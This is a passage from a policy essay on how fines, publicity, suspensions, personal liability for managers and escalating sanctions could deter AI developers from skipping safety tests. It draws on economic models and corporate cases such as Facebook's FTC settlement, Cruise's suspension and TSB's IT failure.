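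Trout works for a company that insures AI products, though it didn't fund this research. He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay isn't the main problem with developers' incentives, and he thinks competition matters more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies, OpenAI and xAI, had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

A developer might also expect the government to rescue it. Trout thinks this could happen if a catastrophe forced the government to act and officials considered the developer vital to the economy or national security. The government could help without paying the developer's debts, by covering the cost of the emergency response or by offering contracts or cheap loans afterwards. If a developer with a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster expected the government to absorb a quarter of the cost, its expected loss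 would be $50 million lower, and it would have less reason to prevent the disaster.

But a disaster could also bring a backlash, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did against the American nuclear industry. Trout's brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the government did little to shield the companies responsible.

### Why authorities accept less

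Even when a company can pay, officials often settle for less than the maximum. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer list several reasons, including fear of harming innocent people, the cost of fighting well-funded defendants, and political pressure. An attorney general who litigates for three years to win a $1 million fine may spend more on the case than the fine brings in.

National pride can also protect a company. Atkinson suggests in *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* (in Harrison, 2025) that governments may be reluctant to punish companies such as Boeing or Volkswagen heavily. Companies also lobby legislators and fund candidates in the hope of weaker rules. AI developers may enjoy similar protection because both Democratic and Republican administrations have increasingly treated the industry as critical, as Trout notes.

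Sometimes the law caps the fine. After a 2018 wildfire destroyed the town of Paradise, California, the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter. It paid the maximum fine, which Harrison puts at $3.4 million, or less than $42,000 for each death.

American federal courts may reduce a fine if paying it would threaten a company's survival. *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure* (Atkinson, 2023) examines 1,911 businesses that these courts sentenced between 2002 and 2020. The courts reduced fines for 54.2% of companies in financial distress, but also for 20.5% of those that were solvent and operating.

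Most of these companies were small. Those with reduced fines had an average of 206 employees, where the data gave a number. But large companies receive reductions too. For 13 public companies, Atkinson could compare what they paid with what the sentencing guidelines recommended. Together they paid $1.08 billion, while the recommended fines totaled at least $9.2 billion.

Atkinson thinks officials often confuse a shortage of cash with an inability to pay. The chipmaker Hynix pleaded guilty to price-fixing in 2005. The sentencing guidelines recommended a fine of at least $268 million, but prosecutors accepted $185 million over five years without interest, partly because Hynix had cooperated and partly because they feared for its survival. Hynix owed more within the year than it had in cash, but its shares were worth over $2 billion and it had just made an operating profit of $310 million in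 three months. Atkinson compares Hynix to a driver who owns a $5 million house and claims to be too poor to pay a speeding ticket.

A public company can usually borrow or sell new shares to pay a fine. Of the 13 companies, ten had a market value above the highest fine the guidelines recommended. Some of the ten might still have struggled to pay, since a company worth $100 million would find it hard to raise $95 million. The homebuilder Beazer, which paid $50 million over fraudulent lending in 2009, had a market value of only about $71 million, so officials had more reason to worry about its 15,000 workers.

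Prosecutors fined the aluminium company Alcoa less than it had gained from bribery, partly on the grounds that a larger fine would reduce its ability to compete and to invest in research. Alcoa's market value was 21 times the fine. An AI developer could similarly argue that a large fine would leave it unable to keep up with its rivals, or with China, and would reduce its spending on safety research.

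If officials reduce fines for financially fragile companies, companies have a reason to become fragile. Atkinson argues that they can take on more debt so that a large fine would threaten jobs. He considers Coffee's proposal to avoid this by making companies pay fines in newly issued shares. Existing shareholders would then own less of the company, but the company would keep its cash.

### How managers' pay can undo a fine

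Suppose the authorities do collect the whole fine. It still has to influence whoever makes the decisions. Admati and colleagues model a company whose shareholders choose how to pay a manager, who then chooses how much of two activities to carry out. One benefits society and the other harms it, but both are profitable. The company has limited capacity, so the amounts of good activity, g, and misconduct, m, can't add up to more than 1. In their worked example,

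profit = 4√g + 3√m − fine

and the harm from misconduct is 15√m. The square roots mean that each extra unit of an activity brings in less than the one before. The manager receives a small share of the profit, but finds work tiring and won't do more than the pay justifies.

With no fine, shareholders make the most money by giving the manager 0.4% of the profit. The manager then devotes 64% of the company's capacity to the good activity and 36% to misconduct.

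Now suppose the government imposes a fine of 0.4√m, so that misconduct brings in 2.6√m instead of 3√m. If the manager's pay stays the same, misconduct falls to 26% of capacity. But the good activity stays at 64%, so a tenth of the company's capacity is idle. Shareholders want to use it, so they raise the manager's share to 0.42%. The manager then works harder at both activities, and misconduct rises to 30%.

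| Situation | Manager's share of profit | Misconduct | Profit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.40% | 0.36 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Small fine, same pay | 0.40% | 0.26 | 4.53 | 7.65 |
| Small fine, adjusted pay | 0.42% | 0.30 | 4.77 | 8.17 |
| Misconduct unprofitable | 0.50% | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The change in pay undoes almost two-fifths of the fine's effect on harm. The shareholders only have to reward the manager for profit. They never have to ask the manager to break the law, and the contract never mentions misconduct.

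A fixed fine, by contrast, is the same however far the company exceeds the legal limit. Suppose the fine is 0.25 and the law allows misconduct of up to 0.20. Staying within the limit costs the company about 0.08 in profit, so it complies, and harm falls from 9 to about 6.7. If the government tightens the limit to 0.05 but leaves the fine unchanged, complying would cost 0.43, which is more than the fine. The company therefore pays the fine, and harm returns to 9.

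AI laws with fixed fines could have the same problem. If a legislature replaced a required test that delays a release by an hour with one that delays it by a month, but kept the $1 million maximum fine, a developer that ran the old test might skip the new one.

### Fines on managers and discounts for cooperation

Fining the manager directly is more effective, because someone who receives 0.4% of the profit loses little when the company is fined. In the example with the tighter limit, if the manager personally faced a fine of 0.04, twice their pay before any fine, shareholders would have to raise the manager's share of profit to almost 9.3% to make the violation worthwhile again. That would cost shareholders about 0.44, slightly more than they would gain, so the fine would deter the violation.

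The shareholders could instead promise to pay the manager's fine, which would cost them only 0.04. Such promises, known as indemnities, are common, and companies also buy insurance for their executives. When PG&E's executives and directors settled a lawsuit over the 2018 fire for $117 million, insurers paid all of it, according to Harrison. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires insurance and indemnities to exclude deliberate crimes. Admati and colleagues point out that the exclusion applies only after a final court ruling, and most cases settle before then.

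The model also gives a reason to doubt the value of discounts for companies that report their own violations. In this version, misconduct continues until the company reports it or the authorities discover it. The next table gives the total expected harm, assuming a 40% chance of discovery in each period. The fine rate is the amount the company pays for each unit of √m, so misconduct is profitable at any rate below 3.

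| Fine rate | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| 1.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

A discount ends the misconduct sooner, but the company also does more of it in the meantime because it expects to pay less. At the highest fine rate, the extra misconduct outweighs the benefit of ending it sooner. At the lower rates, a discount helps slightly, but raising the fine would help much more.

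In the model, a discount never reduces harm when a developer has only one chance to break the rule, as with a test before a particular release. However, the model assumes that reporting can't undo harm already done. If a developer reports escaped agents within hours, other companies may have time to protect themselves, which could justify a discount even if it makes escapes a little more likely.

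Requiring monitoring works better than rewarding it with a smaller fine. In another example, a company receives a 40% discount on its fine for adopting a compliance programme that raises the chance of discovery from 40% to 60%, and expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the law requires the same programme without a discount, expected harm falls to 5.1. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are closer to the compulsory programme, provided that they uncover violations.

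### What the model assumes

The results depend mostly on misconduct remaining profitable after the fine. Admati and colleagues assume this and don't show how often it is true. If the fine rate reaches 3, misconduct brings in nothing, and shareholders want the manager to do none of it. They still pay the manager out of profit, but that pay now encourages only the good activity. A fixed fine can have the same effect. If the law bans misconduct completely, obeying it reduces the company's profit by 1, so any fine above 1 is enough.

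The model is therefore an argument only against small fines. The first improvement in enforcement may achieve less than officials expect, but a fine large enough to make the violation unprofitable can end it. In the example of the week's head start, that fine would have to exceed $222 million.

The model also assumes a single manager and shareholders who care only about money. It has no customers who might leave, so it is well suited to studying fines that carry no reputational cost. Real shareholders may not notice that a fine has made a manager less energetic, and they rarely renegotiate an executive's pay when the law changes. The paper doesn't measure how often companies adjust pay in this way. Its prediction about indemnities is easier to believe, because companies already offer them.

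### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

Facebook kept its customers despite a large fine. In July 2019 it agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order on users' privacy. That was by far the largest privacy fine any authority had imposed. It equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and 23% of its profit that year.

When news of the settlement leaked on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose by 1.8%, adding about $10 billion to its market value. Facebook had said in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of the cost. Investors may have been relieved that the FTC hadn't demanded more or restricted how Facebook used data for advertising.

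Facebook's revenue grew by 27% in 2019. The company had violated its users' privacy, but its paying customers were advertisers, who had less reason to leave.

Nobody has publicly established how much Facebook gained from the violations, so it is unclear whether a $5 billion fine was enough to deter them. If Facebook had expected a one-in-five chance of paying, the fine would have deterred only violations worth less than $1 billion to the company. Its revenue rose by about $15 billion in 2018 alone, so the gains would have exceeded $1 billion if the violations had produced more than about a fifteenth of that increase. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, thought the penalty was too small given what Facebook had gained.

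The settlement also imposed duties for 20 years. Facebook had to create a privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it, and report incidents affecting 500 or more users within 30 days. An independent assessor had to check its privacy programme every two years, and executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, now called Meta, had not fully complied with the settlement. The agency said the assessor had found gaps in Meta's privacy programme, and accused the company of misleading parents about whom children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. Meta called the action a political stunt. The allegation is weak evidence that the fine failed, because some of the conduct dated from before the settlement. But the FTC might not have learned of the gaps without the assessor, and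 a fine alone would not have put an assessor in place.

A fine of 9% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $413 million, enough to deter the company from taking the week's head start. So Facebook's experience doesn't show that a fine of that proportion would always be too small to deter AI violations.

### Founders, public benefit and staff with shares

In the model, shareholders use pay to motivate a manager who would otherwise work too little. Meta's shareholders don't have this control over Zuckerberg, because his own shares carry a majority of the votes, and he doesn't need extra pay to want profit. A founder with voting control who owns 10% of a company bears $10 million of a $100 million fine, far more than the model's manager would. But he also receives 10% of the gain, and other shareholders can't dismiss him for taking the risk.

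Founders may also care about more than money. Trout notes that several leaders of AI companies speak of advanced AI as deciding humanity's future. A founder who believes this, and thinks his company is the most responsible, may think a fine is worth paying to build it first. A penalty based on expected harm would hardly affect him if he were sure that his model was safe, but a fine for skipping a test would still apply whatever he believed.

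OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public-benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members hold no shares can elect most of Anthropic's. These arrangements let directors refuse to commit a profitable violation, a possibility the model leaves out.

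However, they don't force directors to refuse, and a member of the public generally can't sue if directors put profit first. Companies can also abandon the structure, as xAI did in 2024. Admati and colleagues are very sceptical that declarations of corporate purpose can do much while a company's main aim is still to raise its share value.

Many employees at AI developers own shares too, so they have a financial interest in early releases. Suppose an engineer's shares are worth $5 million in a company valued at $500 billion. If the company is fined $1 million, her share of the fine is $10, while a release that raises the company's value by 1% adds $50,000 to the value of her shares. If she reports a violation and the release is delayed, she and her colleagues lose those gains.

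But staff can also put pressure on managers. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned, and he returned within days. They were defending their chief executive rather than a safety rule, but the episode suggests that a large group of researchers could hurt a company far more than any state fine would.

### The race to release first

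Competition encourages some kinds of safety. For example, a developer can win customers by making its model invent fewer facts. Trout argues that competition does not encourage developers to prevent rare catastrophes in the same way, because doing so brings no visible improvement that customers will pay for. A start-up may also fear losing its investors if it falls behind, which is a more immediate threat than a disaster that might never happen.

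A race to release first affects how well a fine deters developers. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and the first to release will earn $500 million and the second $100 million. If both run a compulsory test, or both skip it, each has an even chance of being first and expects to earn $300 million. If only one skips the test, that developer is certain to be first.

| | Rival runs the test | Rival skips the test |
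|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | $300 million | $100 million |
| Developer skips the test | $500 million | $300 million |

A developer gains $200 million by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. If neither fears a fine, both skip it, and each earns $300 million, the same as if both had run it. If a developer that skipped the test had a one-in-five chance of paying a fine, a fine above $1 billion would make both run it. Neither would then pay a fine, and each would still earn $300 million. A developer might welcome a fine that large if it trusted the state to enforce it equally, but if the fine were $1 million, both would still skip the test.

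The race also makes it harder to calculate a fine based on gain. If both developers skip the test, each could truthfully tell a court that it earned no more than it would have if both had obeyed the law. Yet each broke the law for an advantage of $200 million.

Damage to the industry's shared reputation could deter developers, but only partly. If an accident would cost five equal developers $100 billion between them, the one that causes it bears only $20 billion. Trout describes how American nuclear operators responded to this problem after Three Mile Island by creating an industry body that inspects plants. Its findings now affect their insurance premiums. AI developers have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is far from playing that role.

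The Anh Han and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, modelled sanctions in a technology race. Participants can move faster by ignoring safety, and punishment slows down those who do. In some conditions punishment reduced unsafe development, but in others it slowed innovation that would have been worth the risk. Rewarding safe participants avoided that slowdown.

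In their model, punishment slows a developer down. A fine takes money instead, so it would have a similar effect only if it left the developer with noticeably less to spend on its next AI model, and a $1 million fine would not do that.

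## Sanctions that add what a fine lacks

A state that can't raise its fines far enough has other ways to penalise a violation. It can publicise the violation, stop the company from selling, hold individual managers responsible, or threaten a harsher sanction each time the company fails to comply.

### Publicity

The best evidence on publicity comes from comparing workplaces that paid nearly the same fine. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever a workplace's penalties reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. Where the threshold was $40,000, a factory that owed $41,000 was therefore much more likely to appear in the paper than one that owed $39,000.

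*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the penalty cutoff above which OSHA publicized violations to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so companies had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it.

Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* looks mainly at workplaces in the same sector as a penalised workplace and within 5 kilometres of it. Over the next three years, inspectors found about 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at these workplaces if the penalty had been just above OSHA's cutoff for a press release rather than just below it. But crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because OSHA's offices didn't follow the rule strictly. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection after a press release, a 73% fall from the average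 of 2.36 without one.

Serious accidents became rarer too. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at all, however close they were.

The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release. The draft estimated 40 or more, but it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, and the effect extended to 50 kilometres.

The press releases might have worked as the fines on paper mills did, by teaching managers that the regulator was tough. Johnson doubts this because neighbouring workplaces didn't concentrate on the kinds of violation that the press release described, and because the publicised workplaces seemed to improve more than others that had paid almost the same fine, though this second result comes from a small sample. Neither result rules out that some managers just learned that OSHA issues large fines.

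Johnson's preferred explanation is that managers feared how their workers would react. Workplaces improved only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Customers can react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

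These workers were in danger themselves, so the study doesn't show that publicity works when a company endangers only outsiders. Some older case studies suggest that it can. *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (Fisse and Braithwaite, 1983) draws mainly on interviews at 17 multinational companies that had gone through public scandals. Only a few of the scandals had a financial impact, and only five led to criminal convictions. Even so, executives complained of lost prestige, low morale, distraction from their work and humiliation in the witness box. Every case led to some worthwhile reform, although many companies made only piecemeal changes.

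One of the companies was Allied Chemical, which had dumped waste from the pesticide Kepone into the James River in Virginia. The pollution damaged the local fishing industry and endangered people who ate the fish. Fisse and Braithwaite recounted in *Corporate Offences* (1987) that bad publicity led the company to make substantial changes. But publicity wasn't the only pressure on Allied, which also faced a $13.2 million fine. The judge cut the fine to $5 million after the company gave $8 million to an environmental fund. The research also has no comparison group of companies that did similar things and stayed out of the news.

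Publicity can probably influence a developer that endangers only outsiders, but mostly through its managers' pride and its staff's conscience. Their reactions are harder to predict than those of customers who feel unsafe. Managers who believe a skipped test was unnecessary, for example, may only feel misunderstood.

An official announcement also has to give people new information. One of Johnson's examples is a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, whose violations appeared in the local paper on the day of OSHA's press release. Few people would otherwise have heard of the violations. OpenAI is already in the news every day, so another critical article may have no effect.

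Fisse and Braithwaite recommended that courts order companies to publish details of their offences and to disclose any reforms and disciplinary action that followed. A court could similarly order a developer to tell each business customer which test it skipped and who approved the decision.

Companies also try to control bad publicity. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's financial regulator imposed heavier fines and made more use of publicity, and companies responded by managing the damage to their reputations while they negotiated settlements. A developer might offer to pay a fine quickly in exchange for a vague announcement from the attorney general, because it hardly needs the money and values its reputation much more.

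### Suspension

When a regulator suspends a product, the company loses sales whether or not its customers care about the violation. This happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors.

On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging.

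Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a safety driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited both the danger of the vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. The statement set no end date. Cruise then grounded its driverless cars across the country, saying it wanted to "earn public trust", as Hull and Welch reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023).

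The federal penalties came about a year later. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and then agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) puts Cruise's 2023 loss at $3.48 billion, a rate at which the two penalties together equalled about five hours of losses.

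The suspension hurt Cruise more than the penalties did, but it may not be why the business closed. Fortune (2024) reports that GM blamed the closure on the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year and might have closed anyway. The crash and the misleading report would also have damaged trust in Cruise even if California had not suspended its permits.

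Unlike a fixed fine, a suspension costs a company more if it sells more. In the example of the week's head start, a developer gains about $44 million by releasing a model a week early. If the model keeps bringing in $44 million a week, suspending it for five weeks costs the developer about $222 million. That is the minimum fine if the chance of having to pay is one in five. The same five weeks would be enough for a developer a tenth of the size, because each week of suspension costs about as much as the week's head start brought in. More generally,

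length of suspension > length of head start / chance of suspension

Suspending a model doesn't require a court to estimate what the developer gained from the violation, but the state has to act while the model is still valuable to the developer. If it suspends the model a year later, after the developer has replaced it, the developer loses almost nothing.

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can stop sales. Days after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using them. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone late on 12 June (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).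 The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

This gives an idea of what lost days can cost, though it wasn't a punishment for a safety violation. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter averaged $127 million a day. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that (an invented share), 18 days without them cost about $229 million in sales, slightly more than the $222 million in the example. There is no reliable public figure for the true loss, which may have been much smaller because the models were new and customers could go back to older ones. But even at only 1% of revenue, each day without the models would have cost more than California's maximum fine for one violation.

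Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model for safety reasons, and the Commission can discuss voluntary commitments with the provider first. This power is untested, and a recall works only if the developer still controls access to the model. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, thousands of people may already have copies.

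Anthropic's draft US bill would let a federal judge in Washington halt an AI release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on reporting by Politico. The bill would cover risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then take its evidence to the judge, and no other authority in the country could order a halt.

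A judge would give developers some protection against orders as broad and sudden as the one in June. But the bill's halts are meant to prevent disasters, not punish violations. If a developer skips a test and its model turns out to be safe, there is nothing to halt, and the developer keeps its head start. Fines would have to deter that violation. The policy framework behind the bill includes fines tied to worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

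Anthropic's interests are mixed. When it published the framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. But Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl, reports that the company objected when senators considered giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. At the same time, it pushed to require developers to disclose risks publicly.

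### Personal responsibility

A fine on a company may barely affect the manager who approved the violation. Since March 2016, British banks have had to assign responsibility for the main parts of their business to named senior managers, and Britain later extended the system to most other financial companies. Regulators approve these managers before they start, and a written statement lists what each one is responsible for. If the company breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

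British rules also forbid financial companies from paying a manager's regulatory fine or insuring against it. This stops shareholders from covering the fine directly, though they can still offset it by raising the manager's pay.

One British case closely resembles the premature release of an AI model. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many couldn't get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year, one of them fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that a key supplier was ready for the move. His fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's, but he had to pay it himself, and the regulator publicly named him as at fault.

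It is hard to tell whether the British system has made managers more careful. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, reported in 2020 that a large majority of the companies it surveyed saw a positive effect on behaviour. But companies have good reason to tell their own supervisor that its rules are working. The rules also applied to every bank at once, so there are no exempt British banks to use as a comparison.

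Regulators have penalised few managers under the system. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped that requirement before the rules took effect. A separate law allows up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail, but nobody has gone to prison under it.

Managers may also protect themselves instead of the public. A head of safety who fears a personal fine might delay a release until the tests are complete, but might also only collect enough signed memos to look careful. A company could give the responsibility to someone too junior to stop a release. Regulators with the power to approve appointments can prevent this by rejecting such a person, but no American state has that power over AI developers.

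New York's draft RAISE Act 2.0 would impose daily fines and also require a company officer to sign a certification. The certification could help even if the state never prosecuted anyone. An officer who has to sign will want evidence from the people below her, and she can't easily say afterwards that nobody told her about a missing test. If the team hasn't run the test, she has to delay the release, refuse to sign or lie.

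Certification is less useful for punishing people, because prosecutors usually have to prove what the officer knew. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and a knowingly false certification can mean prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under that law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud.

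### Escalating sanctions

Regulators can use these sanctions in order of severity instead of choosing one for every case. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged them in a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base by persuading the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones. If the company still doesn't comply, the regulator suspends its licence and finally revokes it. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the base, because companies would know that harsher sanctions would follow.

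Suppose a regulator asks a developer to fix its weak containment, which would cost $20 million. If the worst penalty for refusing is a $1 million fine, refusing is cheaper. Now suppose refusing could lead to a suspension that would cost the developer $100 million, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator will impose it. The expected cost of refusing is then $50 million, so the developer makes the repair and the regulator doesn't have to suspend anything.

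Blundell and colleagues simulated American air-pollution enforcement and found that escalation kept pollution down with much lower fines, which supports this reasoning. But they tested only the escalation of inspections and fines, not whether persuasion should come first or whether factories feared losing a licence.

Escalation is less suitable for catastrophic risks. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator facing such a risk may need to go straight to the higher levels of the enforcement pyramid. A developer about to release a model that can help someone make a biological weapon shouldn't get a warning letter first. The pyramid also assumes that the regulator will deal with the company again, which is too late if the first violation causes the catastrophe.

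California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, but it let the company keep testing with a safety driver behind the wheel and told it what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. The state could still impose further restrictions if Cruise refused to cooperate, and Cruise could regain what it had lost by cooperating.

The EU can use most of the enforcement pyramid with AI developers, from requests for information through voluntary commitments and fines to the withdrawal of a model. California's SB 53 gives the state's attorney general no step above the fine. He can ask a court for an injunction under other state laws, as he has done in the OpenAI case, but the court may take months or years to decide.

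### Mistakes, users and empty threats

Severe sanctions do more damage when a regulator gets the facts wrong. A state can refund a $1 million fine if a court later finds that the developer obeyed the law. It can't easily bring back customers who left during a five-week suspension, or repair the career of a manager it wrongly banned. Developers that fear such mistakes may delay safe and useful releases. Regulators can reduce the risk by asking a judge to review the evidence first, but the developer keeps selling the model during the review.

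A suspension also hurts people who did nothing wrong. If hospitals use a model to check prescriptions, shutting it off could cause more harm than the violation did. During the Fable 5 suspension, American users lost access because of an order about foreigners. Officials will therefore hesitate to suspend a widely used model. Its developer knows this, so the threat of suspension deters it less as more people come to depend on the model.

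A severe penalty that developers think is unlikely can deter less than a moderate one they think is likely. If a shutdown would cost a developer $2 billion but the developer sees only a one-in-1,000 chance of it, the expected loss is $2 million. A $20 million fine with a one-in-five chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $4 million, twice as much. Developers may stop taking a regulator's strongest powers into account if it never uses them.

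Narrower suspensions would be easier to carry out. A regulator could bar a developer from signing up new customers for a model while existing ones kept their access. It could also make a developer that skipped a test wait five weeks before releasing its next model. That delay would be several times longer than the head start the developer gained by skipping the test, and hospitals could keep using the models they already had.
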